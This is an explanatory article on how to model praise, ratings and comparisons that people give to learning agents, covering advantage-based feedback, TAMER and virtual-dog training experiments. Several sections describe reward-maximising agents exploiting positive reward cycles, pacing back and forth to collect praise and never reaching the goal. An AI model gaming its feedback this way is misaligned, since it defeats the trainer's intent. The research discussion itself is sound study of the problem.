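# How to model the evaluative feedback people give to learning agents

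## What does a model of human feedback have to explain?

Evaluative feedback is a person's assessment of a learner's behaviour that doesn't show what to do instead. Examples include praise, scolding, a score out of ten and a choice between two recorded attempts. Researchers have used such feedback to train software agents and robots since the 2000s. Companies that build language models also use it, mostly as comparisons between pairs of answers, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluative feedback is appealing partly because judging behaviour is often easier than performing it. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the person to a sports coach, who may be unable to perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful comments.

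Some researchers count interpreting human feedback among the main difficulties of learning from it. A learning algorithm receives a number or a button press, and it needs a rule that links this signal to what the person wants before it can adjust anything. They have proposed several such rules, and each leads to a different kind of algorithm.

A dog habitually tramples a flowerbed on its way to the house. One day it walks all the way round the garden instead, and its owner praises it. This route is better than the flowerbed but worse than a short paved path that was open the whole time. If the dog treats the praise as a reward in itself, it should go the long way round again to get more. If it takes the praise to mean that the action was correct, it will settle on the long way and never try the path. If it takes the praise to mean "better than what you usually do", it has learned something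 true and still has a reason to keep looking for a better route. The dog and the flowerbed come from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), which used them in an experiment designed to separate the first two interpretations.

People seem to handle this kind of praise without trouble. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes Maria, a toddler struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles, encourages her and leaves the room, and Maria keeps trying until the box opens. Maria treats the smiles as evidence that she is getting closer to opening the box. A learner who valued only the smiles would have stopped trying once her mother left.

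### States, actions and values

Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process so that they can state the rival readings exactly. The process consists of a set of states the learner can be in; a set of actions; a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward function R(s, a), which scores each step; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. The learner's policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An optimal policy, π*, has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

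Reward belongs to one step, whereas value is a forecast. In the 2017 paper Ho and colleagues explain the difference with a jar of honey: eating the honey is rewarding, and opening the jar is valuable only because eating comes next. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the learner follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

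Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of V^π(s′) over the possible next states s′)

V^π(s) = the average of Q^π(s, a) over actions, each weighted by π(s, a)

The advantage of an action under the current policy is the gap between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average in that state. Averaged over the learner's own choices it always comes to zero, so a learner cannot beat its own average all the time. Replacing π with an optimal policy gives the optimal advantage:

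A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

A* is zero for a best action and negative for any other, because no action can beat the best one. The calculation is the same as for A^π, except that A* compares an action with the best the learner could do rather than with the learner's current policy.

### A probability for every signal

A feedback model is a rule that gives the probability of each possible signal f, silence included, in each situation:

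P(f | s, a, g) or P(f | s, a, g, π)

Here g is the person's goal, which a researcher may write as a reward function or as a target policy, the behaviour the person wants to see in the end. The second form of the model adds the learner's current policy, so the same person with the same goal can give different feedback on the same action in the same state once the learner's policy has changed. A deterministic rule is a special case. For example, the "feedback function" of Ho and colleagues (2015) maps a state, an action and the next state to one positive or negative number, and the target policy determines the pattern of these numbers.

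A model could also condition feedback on other variables. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a "feedback state" with three parts: the person's knowledge and tiredness, the options the interface offers, and the condition of the learning agent. Most algorithms leave out nearly all of this.

The most widely used general recipe treats every signal as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, ask first which options the person was choosing among, and then which stretch of behaviour each option stands for. They call the second link the grounding, ψ. The person then picks option c with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward r of the behaviour it stands for:

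P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option almost every time. The learner can use this rule with Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the observed signal. It starts with a probability for each possible goal, then raises the probability of those under which the signal was likely.

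Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an algorithm cannot infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how the person's goals produce it. They split a person into a reward function, which holds the goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the goals and always outputs the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the simplest pairs are degenerate ones of this sort, and a pair with every goal reversed is about as simple as the sensible pair. The result also applies to feedback, since praising and scolding are behaviour, so an owner who praises what she wants can leave the same record as one who praises what she hates.

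Work on feedback of unknown meaning also shows that a learner needs assumptions about the feedback. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) introduced a problem of the same name, in which a learner sees a response to each action and must work out both what the response means and how to act. The paper proves that this is possible under three assumptions: the response carries information about a hidden reward; given that reward, the response does not depend on the situation or the action; and random actions tend to earn little reward. Together, these assumptions are a loose model of feedback. A follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), shows that the task is impossible with no assumptions, even where the response and the situation together determine the hidden reward. If the response only repeats the situation and the action, two environments with opposite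 rewards look the same to the learner, so an algorithm that succeeds in one must fail in the other.

An algorithm can rely on a model of feedback that nobody wrote down. A programmer who feeds button presses into an ordinary reinforcement learner has assumed that the presses behave like the output of a reward function. The need for a model is clearest in learning from comparisons, where the usual procedure looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this objective is "under-specified" until someone supplies the formula for the probability of a choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

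### Live praise, ratings and choices

People's signals reach learners in three main forms, and the differences matter for what a model has to explain.

A trainer who gives live praise or blame reacts to the learner's actions with a delay, so the algorithm has to work out which moment each signal refers to. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the lag at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot they trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken about 6 to 24 further actions by the time the feedback arrived. A live trainer also sees the learner's history and can form a view of its habits, which makes the version of the model that includes π plausible.

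To give a rating, a person judges one recorded stretch of behaviour at leisure and places it on a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises the rater's options as that single recording paired with any number between a lowest and a highest score. The scale does not define what a six out of ten is relative to, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that judging one item in isolation puts a heavy burden on the rater to stay consistent. Ratings also need not follow the score that the experimenter has in mind. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which people rated a fixed set of recorded segments and frequently gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar returns from the environment, while simulated raters did not. The study does not show whether these differences were noise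 or a real preference that the environment's reward missed, so anyone building a feedback model has to decide which to assume.

In a comparison, a rater sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. In the experiments that made the method popular in deep learning, the segments lasted one to two seconds. Each segment is the reference point for the other, so the rater does not have to keep a consistent scale across judgments. But it is hard to tell from one choice which moment in a segment decided it. Models of comparison differ in whether the rater adds up the rewards collected in each segment or the quality of the decisions.

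The three forms of feedback do not appear to be interchangeable, so a model fitted to one may not work for the others. The 2023 survey of RLHF cites a finding that the preferences people express through ratings disagree significantly with those they express through rankings.

### One junction, several predictions

A small example with numbers shows how far the models part. A learner stands at a junction on the way to the house and has three options:

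- a1, cut through the flowerbed;
- a2, go the long way round;
- a3, take the short clean path.

Each option gives an immediate reward of −1 for the effort of the step. The rest of the walk then adds 3 after a1, 7 after a2 and 11 after a3. With no discounting (γ = 1), the action values are 2, 6 and 10. The learner already behaves perfectly after the junction, so these values stay fixed and only its choice of turn can change.

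If the person's signal equalled the quantity each model names, the person would give the following feedback.

| What the feedback measures | a1, flowerbed | a2, long way | a3, short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct or not | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal advantage A* | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Advantage A^π, learner always takes a1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Advantage A^π, learner always takes a2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
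| Advantage A^π, learner always takes a3 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The definitions of reward, correct-or-not and advantage feedback follow *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). Its correct-or-not signal is 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. In the 2015 version by Ho and colleagues, the teacher responds negatively to a wrong action, which would put blame in the first two cells of the correct-or-not row.

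The middle column shows the puzzle of the praised dog. A learner that always tramples the flowerbed earns praise of 4 for going the long way round. Once it habitually goes the long way, the same move earns nothing, and once it has found the short path, the move earns blame of −4, although the owner's wishes have not changed. These numbers illustrate an argument by MacGlashan and colleagues, who used three ranked actions to show that advantage feedback first rewards and later punishes a second-best move. Their experiment with a virtual dog suggests that people give feedback this way.

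Suppose the learner takes the short path with probability p and the flowerbed otherwise. Its average return at the junction is 2 + 8p, so the advantage of the long way is 6 − (2 + 8p) = 4 − 8p. Praise for the long way gradually shrinks as the learner improves, reaches zero at p = 1/2, and turns into blame after that. The advantage of the short path, 8 − 8p, also shrinks but never becomes negative, so an owner who follows this rule praises the right move less and less as the dog learns to make it every time.

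All four advantage rows rank the actions in the same order and keep them 4 apart, and only the zero point changes. The last row is identical to the A* row because a learner that always takes the short path is already optimal, so its own average is the best possible. The zero point would cancel out if a rater compared a1 with a2 at this junction, but it matters a great deal for live praise because it determines whether the learner hears "good dog" or "bad dog".

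The choice model of Jeon and colleagues gives similar results. It treats praise as choosing what the learner did over what the person expected it to do, and blame as the reverse. If β = 1 and each route is scored by its total return, an owner who expected the flowerbed and sees the long way praises with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²), about 98%. An owner who expected the short path praises the same walk with probability about 2%. If the expectation follows the learner's habits, the model behaves like A^π, and if the owner always expects the best route, it behaves like A*.

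The models also lead a learner to different conclusions from the same event. Suppose the dog doesn't know whether its owner likes the long way or the short path best. It has always taken the flowerbed, but it tries the long way once and hears praise. Under the correct-or-not model, the dog concludes that the long way is the target. Under the advantage model, the owner would praise the long way in either case, so the dog can conclude only that the long way is better than the flowerbed. If the dog assumes the first model but the owner follows the second, the dog will settle on the long way even if the owner likes the short path best.

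*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of reward shaping (adding extra signals to speed up learning), treats the top row of the table as mistaken about people. According to the survey, the central theoretical contribution of this research is the recognition that human feedback is not the reward of a decision process. The survey places any signal that depends on the learner's current competence closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

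### How to judge a feedback model

A feedback model can face three tests, and Knox and colleagues put two models of comparison through all of them.

One test of a model is whether it predicts the feedback people give. To compare models, an experiment needs cases where their predictions differ. In the junction example, both the correct-or-not model and the A^π model predict praise when a dog that usually tramples the flowerbed takes the short path, so that praise is weak evidence for either model. Comparing the feedback that learners with different habits receive for taking the long way would distinguish the two.

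Another question is whether feedback that followed the model would carry enough information. This is about what kind of feedback would be worth having if people could be persuaded to give it. In the strict sense, a model passes if it is identifiable, meaning that unlimited feedback generated by it would determine which policies are optimal. At the junction alone, reward feedback is −1 for every choice, so the learner has to collect the later rewards and add them up to tell the choices apart. Correct-or-not feedback identifies the short path at once but leaves the other two choices tied, whereas the A* signal would rank them. If someone shuts the short path, a learner with only correct-or-not feedback has no reason to prefer the long way over the flowerbed.

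The remaining test is whether an algorithm built on the model learns to behave well. Shah and colleagues ran three algorithms on a ten-by-ten grid, each for 150 episodes and ten repetitions, under reward, correct-or-not and advantage feedback. TAMER, an early method that learns to predict the trainer's signal and takes the action with the highest prediction, did well with correct-or-not feedback but poorly with reward feedback. TAMER looks only one step ahead, and at the junction all three actions score −1 on that step, so it cannot tell which is best. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future rewards, and Shah and colleagues' own method both reached high reward under all three schemes. A program generated all the feedback, so these runs show how well the algorithms learn from each signal but not which signal a person would send.

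## Is praise meant as reward to be collected, or as a message?

The simplest way to learn from praise and blame is to treat them as the reward of the task. Each signal becomes a number f, positive for praise and negative for blame, and the learner looks for the behaviour that gives the largest total f. In the formula for the action value, f replaces the reward R(s, a).

One reading treats praise as a reward, worth having for its own sake, like food. Psychologists long assumed that parents and dog owners teach by supplying rewards that the learner tries to get. This reading is also convenient for programmers, because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use human signals as rewards without any changes.

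One early example was Cobot, an agent that Isbell and colleagues placed in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it learned from rewards that users gave it. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a simulated cooking task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, review this work and count it as a success. In some studies, agents that used human reward learned better than agents with only a programmed reward. In others, including Cobot, human reward let users who could not program shape an agent to their preferences. Ho and colleagues (2017) judge the same research much more harshly. They call the results of training reward-maximising machines by hand "spectacularly disappointing" and cite Cobot as a case where machines unlearned their initial training or picked up habits that the trainers failed to notice.

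The discount factors in these systems help explain how both verdicts could be reasonable. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and the cooking agent 0.75. At γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% of its full value. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13%. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that the systems that learned from human reward hardly looked ahead. A system that does look ahead when learning from human reward can go badly wrong.

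### How praise can keep a learner from the goal

Suppose a dog stands three steps from the house. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step back. If the dog walks straight home, it earns 3 and the episode ends. If it takes one step forward and one step back, it earns 0.5 and is where it started. Twenty of these laps earn 10, and the dog can still earn another 3 by going home. A dog that wants as much praise as possible should therefore never go in, even though its owner judged every step correctly.

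Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle: a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it began with a net gain. Ng, Harada and Russell described the problem in 1999 for rewards that programmers add to speed up learning. With discounting, the condition is

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

where the last action returns the learner to its first state.

Whether a cycle does harm depends on how far ahead the learner looks. On the last tile before the house, the dog can finish for +1, or step back and go round forever, which is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.75, going round is worth about 0.57, so the dog goes in. At γ = 0.9, it is worth about 2.1, so the dog turns back. The dog's choice changes at about γ = 0.82, which is above the values that Cobot and the cooking agent used. At γ = 0.99, going round is worth nearly 25, so the owner would have to offer more than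 that to get the dog to enter the house.

An owner can break the cycle by praising the early steps less or scolding backward steps more. In this example, −1 for a step back would bring each lap's total reward to zero. But Ho and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that a trainer who rewards progress has to watch for every way of undoing it and punish each one enough, and larger tasks have more of them.

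Ho, Cushman and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). If the trainer's rule for giving feedback stays the same over time, and some loop that departs from the target behaviour earns more reward than the target does, then no reward-maximising learner will settle on the target. Such a learner ends up with the behaviour that earns the most reward from every state, and there is at least one state from which the target does not.

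### Training a virtual dog

Researchers can use positive reward cycles to find out what trainers mean by their praise. A trainer who thinks of praise as an incentive should avoid creating cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but one who thinks of it as a comment on the action has no reason to worry about them. A learner that interprets praise as "that was right" gains nothing by receiving it twice. Ho and colleagues called these two views the reward-maximising and action-feedback hypotheses in 2015, when they reported two experiments, and the 2019 paper added five more.

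A dog started at the bottom left of a nine-tile grid and had to reach a house at the top right by going up two tiles and then right two tiles, without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, that covered every possible step from every tile. After each move they set a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

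Ho and colleagues were especially interested in a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path for three steps, cuts down through two garden tiles, and steps left to return to the start. Someone who rewards correct moves and punishes incorrect ones will reward four of these steps and punish two. People's feedback on this loop totaled +1.20 on average.

Adding up slider positions might misrepresent how people weigh a shock against a treat, so the researchers also asked participants what a dog would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers to judge the loops through the garden, and counted a walk back and forth along the path as a cycle if both steps earned positive feedback. By this standard, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one cycle. When the researchers instead computed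 the best behaviour for a reward-maximising learner with γ = 0.99, it was to go round in a loop under the feedback of 38 participants.

The cycles came from which moves people rewarded, not from general kindness. Over all 24 moves the average signal was −0.03, so people punished about as much as they rewarded.

The type of feedback did not seem to matter either. Shocks and treats look like incentives, while scolding and praise look like comments, so people might have used the two kinds differently. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people, letting half use only physical signals (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal ones of different strengths. In the physical group 36 of 40 people created a cycle, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

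Only one of the original 39 people gave feedback that looked designed for a reward-maximising learner. Ho and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of responses. Fifteen rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the action-feedback hypothesis predicts, but another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second pattern, which the researchers call "state training". State training makes the cycles worse, because a dog can collect praise in both directions. Most of these 16 people had understood the task. Before it began, 11 of them had mentioned getting to the house when they described what the dog should learn.

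A trainer might start with generous praise and withdraw it once the learner has improved, as animal trainers do. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a fixed script, improving steadily and then performing perfectly for two days, but the trainers believed their feedback was working. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop. Trainers still gave the loop a positive total, +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a net reward.

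A longer version, with 41 people and seven perfect days, gave a weaker result. The loop now earned +0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Praise for the early steps along the path had fallen by about 0.05 a day, but was still around 0.43 on the day of the loop. These results are the least favourable to the idea that praise only marks an action as correct, since a correct action remains correct on the seventh day. Trainers may have been weaning the dog off rewards or responding to its improvement, which they followed closely. Their estimates of its ability correlated at 0.93 with the true figure. Even so, trainers could easily have removed the cycle by making its total clearly negative, and on average they did not.

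### When the learner exploits the praise

These results don't rule out the view that people mean praise as reward. If γ is close to zero, the learner considers only the next signal, and a trainer should give the same feedback under both hypotheses. A trainer who thinks dogs are short-sighted could therefore praise every right step and still mean the praise as an incentive. The questions about preferences only partly answer this objection, because a person can believe that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises without believing that it would plan a detour to get the praises. A better test is to let trainers watch a learner take the detour and see how the trainers respond.

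Ho and colleagues built six learners for this purpose. Four of them maximised reward. Two of the four learned by trial and error with Q-learning, and the other two had a correct map of the garden and planned ahead. The remaining two learners treated each signal as evidence about the target policy π* and updated their beliefs with Bayes' theorem:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

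Here the chance of a signal f is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches the target and to 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it does not. A treat multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e², or about 7.4, and praise multiplies them by about 2.7. If the trainer does nothing, the odds stay the same. A second treat for the same step makes this learner more confident that the step was correct, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

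The researchers first used simulated trainers to check that all six learners could master the task in the ten days available. One trainer rewarded the dog highly for entering the house from the path and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six eventually learned the route from this feedback. A second trainer rewarded each correct step, which worked mainly for the two learners that made inferences.

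Human trainers got results like those of the second simulated trainer. Three experiments, each with 180 people, used a dog that occasionally explored at random, a dog that never did, and a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Trainers expected a bonus if the learner did well on its own afterwards. In all three experiments, they taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the inferring learners to its end. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. Trainers did worst with the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at maximising reward.

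Trainers also did not change their approach when this happened. If they had noticed that the learner was exploiting their praise, they should have praised the early steps less than trainers of the inferring learners did. Ho and colleagues found no such reduction in any of the three experiments. In the first, trainers even gave slightly more praise for these steps to the learners that planned ahead than to the Q-learners.

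This is strong evidence that people don't ordinarily design their praise for a far-sighted, reward-maximising learner, but it doesn't show that they can't. Each trainer gave at most 100 signals, and nobody had told them how the learner used the feedback. Practice or instruction might help, although Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. The learners also had no wishes of their own. A real dog may get tired of walking in circles or want its dinner, and either would make a cycle less attractive.

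### More praise than blame

Knox and Stone approached the same problem as engineers, asking which objective an algorithm should pursue given the signals that people actually send. They started from trainers' bias towards positive feedback. In Thomaz and Breazeal's cooking study, 69.8% of all rewards were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards. In Knox and Stone's own earlier data, 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five of them gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than blame.

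The learner's appearance may affect this bias. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them clear failures. The robot had either a cute face with large eyes or a plainer one. On average, people gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for each negative one, and the plainer robot 1.71. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), but praise outweighed blame for both faces.

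A surplus of praise makes positive reward cycles likely wherever a learner can retrace its steps. Many tasks are also episodic, meaning they end when the learner reaches the goal. In these tasks, a surplus of praise makes reaching the goal unattractive, because the learner can receive no further reward afterward.

Knox and Stone tested how much this matters by varying the discount factor, γ. They had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the reward predicted by models of the feedback that 19 people had given in the car task. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. In these runs, the algorithm collected more predicted praise per episode than it did at γ = 0, when it drove well. However, the 19 people had trained an agent that considered only the next signal, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked further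 ahead.

A second experiment removed this problem by having people train agents live at five discount factors (γ). The agent moved through a 30-cell maze whose shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. It learned a model of the trainer's feedback and constantly recalculated the best plan under that model, so failures could be attributed to the objective rather than to poor planning. Forty-two trainers remained after the researchers removed invalid sessions. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) gave feedback that contained at least one positive cycle, including half of those who gave more blame than praise.

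In Knox and Stone's study, praise made up a smaller share of trainers' feedback at higher discount factors, and at 0.99 and above most trainers gave more blame than praise. One person training an agent at γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that only the punishment key worked. This may be the adjustment that Ho and colleagues did not find, but Knox and Stone counted all the feedback in a session, and an agent that goes round in circles will get more blame whatever the trainer means by it. Ho and colleagues compared praise for the same correct steps, which is a cleaner test of whether trainers had changed their approach.

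The success at γ = 0 does little to support the view that praise is meant as reward. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't add up rewards over time. It works like TAMER, the method whose feedback model Knox and Stone used here, and it chooses the same actions as an algorithm that treats each signal as a judgment of the action. With γ = 0, the trainer also has to judge every step of the behaviour and cannot just mark the goal and let the agent find its own way there.

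### Making the goal a way back to the start

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), kept a long horizon by making the task continuing. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it was returned to the start and could go on earning reward.

The dog and the house show why making the task continuing helps. Twenty laps take 40 steps and earn 10. If the dog returns to the start without using a step each time it enters the house, it can use the same 40 steps to walk towards the house and earn 40, so going home becomes the best way to collect praise. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task leaves the best policy unchanged, because the learner receives the extra amount whatever it does. In an episodic task, the same addition favours staying away from the end, so a trainer's general tendency to praise does less harm when the task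 continues.

The researchers repeated the maze experiment in this form and analysed data from 107 trainers. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time an agent with a long horizon had learned successfully from live human reward.

The long horizon also had a benefit. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the route and started them from each of ten cells off it. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten cells. The researchers then blocked the usual route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or below. The agents that looked further ahead seem to have learned something about where the goal was, whereas the others had learned mainly which way to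 turn in each cell. The off-route test is less conclusive than the blocked-route test because agents with different discount factors may have differed in how often they visited those ten cells during training.

This answers the claim that nobody can train a reward-maximising learner by hand, but the answer depends on the pattern of praise. If the owner gives +1 for any step onto the path, roughly as the 16 "state trainers" did, walking back and forth earns as much per step as going home. The dog then needs a larger reward at the house, or it has no reason to go in.

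The solution also depends on good planning. Recalculating the value of all 30 cells many times a second is easy, but larger tasks have far too many states for that. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updated states near the agent's current position, performance in the continuing maze dropped sharply. Agents took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, up from 93. Knox and Stone suspect positive feedback was again responsible. Unvisited cells started with a value of zero, so cells where the agent had already received praise looked better, and the agent stayed near them.

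A trainer could get an agent out of an episodic maze by punishing every step, since any ending would stop the punishment. Knox and Stone reject this as a general method because the agent would hurry towards a bad ending just as readily. They tested this by adding a pit closer to the start than the goal was, and the continuing version with full planning again did best. For current applications, they advised using a low discount factor and leaving long horizons to research until someone solves the planning problem.

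### What the message might be

The continuing maze shows that an algorithm can sometimes treat praise as reward and still learn what the trainer wanted, but not that trainers mean praise as reward. In the 2017 paper, Ho and colleagues argue that people who give praise expect the learner to work out why they are giving it. They give the example of a student, Allen, who, like Maria with her box, keeps writing the short, clear sentences his mentor praised, even after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work.

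The paper distinguishes two things Allen might have learned. He could have concluded that short sentences lead to something he already wanted, such as readers who understand him. Ho and colleagues call this value feedback. The praise carries information about an action's long-run worth, and the learner adopts that estimate as its own. Or he could have come to enjoy clear writing in itself, which changes what counts as a reward for him. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys may hope for either result. In both cases the lesson remains after the praise stops, and the learner can apply it to actions the teacher never commented on. The daughter might conclude, for instance, that she should also make sure her friend enjoys the toy.

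Studies also suggest that people look for the intention behind the praise and punishment they receive. Ho and colleagues (2019) cite experiments by Meyer and others in which learners took praise as good news if they believed the teacher did not know their ability. If they believed the teacher did know it, praise made them think less of their ability and criticism made them think more of it. A fixed reward could not have opposite effects depending on what the learner thought the teacher knew. In other experiments, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they had understood the punishment as a message.

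Still, the message depends partly on the pleasure or pain it causes. If praise and shocks were arbitrary signs, a trainer could just as easily use shocks to mean "correct", but hardly anyone would. Ho and colleagues accept that people may use feedback as both reward and message, and that nobody could tell the two uses apart for a single isolated action. Their experiments with virtual dogs also studied only the people giving feedback, so they don't show whether, or under what conditions, children and real dogs take everyday praise as a message.

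The experiments may also have led people to use praise to say more than they otherwise would, because the slider was their only way to communicate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, gave 34 people more freedom by showing each of them six videos of robots learning to clean a room or push a box of medicine, and asking how they would help. Praise and blame made up only one of the five kinds of signal people described. They also wanted to correct a movement, demonstrate the task, give the robot information such as a map, or deliberately hold back. Some of their feedback was about what they assumed the robot would do next, which an algorithm that credits every signal to a past action would misread. These people never trained a robot, though, so their answers show what they would like to say but not how they would teach if they had only two buttons.

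Even if praise is a message, it can be interpreted in different ways. In the 2015 and 2019 papers, Ho and colleagues took it to mean that an action was correct, while in the 2017 paper they described the same trainers as reporting the action's value. Both interpretations imply praise for a step towards the house, but they can imply different feedback for a step back along the path. Suppose that reaching the house is worth 1, steps carry no penalty and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the last tile of the path, going in has a value of 1. Stepping back before going in has a value of 0.81, because the reward comes two steps later. A trainer who reports correctness should scold the step back, whereas one who reports value could praise it only slightly less than going in. In the first virtual-dog experiment, the group of 15 responded as trainers reporting correctness would, while the 16 who praised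 any step onto the path came closer to reporting value.

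## Can a signal be read as a fixed verdict on the action?

Trainers who report correctness and trainers who report value both judge an action against the behaviour they ultimately want, so neither needs to know what the dog usually does. A learner can therefore treat each signal as a fixed verdict on one action in one state. The probability of a signal is then P(f | s, a, g), which does not depend on the learner's policy π.

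Reading a signal as a fixed verdict on the action makes learning much simpler than maximising reward. The learner works out the verdict on each action and takes the action with the best verdict. Some algorithms work out the verdict by predicting the signal, while others treat signals as evidence about which action is right.

### TAMER step by step

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for praise and another for blame. TAMER assumes that these signals come from a hidden function H(s, a) in the trainer's head, and it learns an estimate of that function, written Ĥ. It repeats four steps:

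1. Turn any signal since the last time step into a number h. If there was none, go straight to step 4.
2. Divide the credit for h among the agent's recent actions.
3. Compare h with the signal that Ĥ predicted for those actions, and adjust Ĥ to reduce the error.
4. Take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) in the current state.

TAMER learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied with the agent.

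The second step matters when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone assume a probability density for the trainer's delay. An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which equals the area under the density over the period when the action took place. In their simulated car task, the agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, and the density was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted so quickly. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1.

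In the 2009 experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the state and the action. With credit c for each recent action and φ for its list of features, the update is

φ̄ = the sum of c × φ over recent actions

w ← w + η (h − w · φ̄) φ̄

Here w is the list of weights and η is a small step size. If the trainer's signal is higher than predicted, the update raises the prediction for the recent actions and for similar actions in other states.

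### Why it looks no further ahead

With its discount factor γ set to 0, TAMER ignores all later signals. As the junction by the flowerbed showed, this fails if the trainer reports immediate reward. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects. For example, an owner praises the turn onto the short path because of the walk that follows. TAMER therefore has much less to work out than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which has to determine which of its many past actions led to a reward.

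Zhang and colleagues describe the signal in TAMER as roughly the action value Q under the policy the trainer wants. If that policy is optimal, the signal resembles Q*. At the junction, Q* is highest for the short path, so a dog that simply chooses the action with the highest value takes the correct path.

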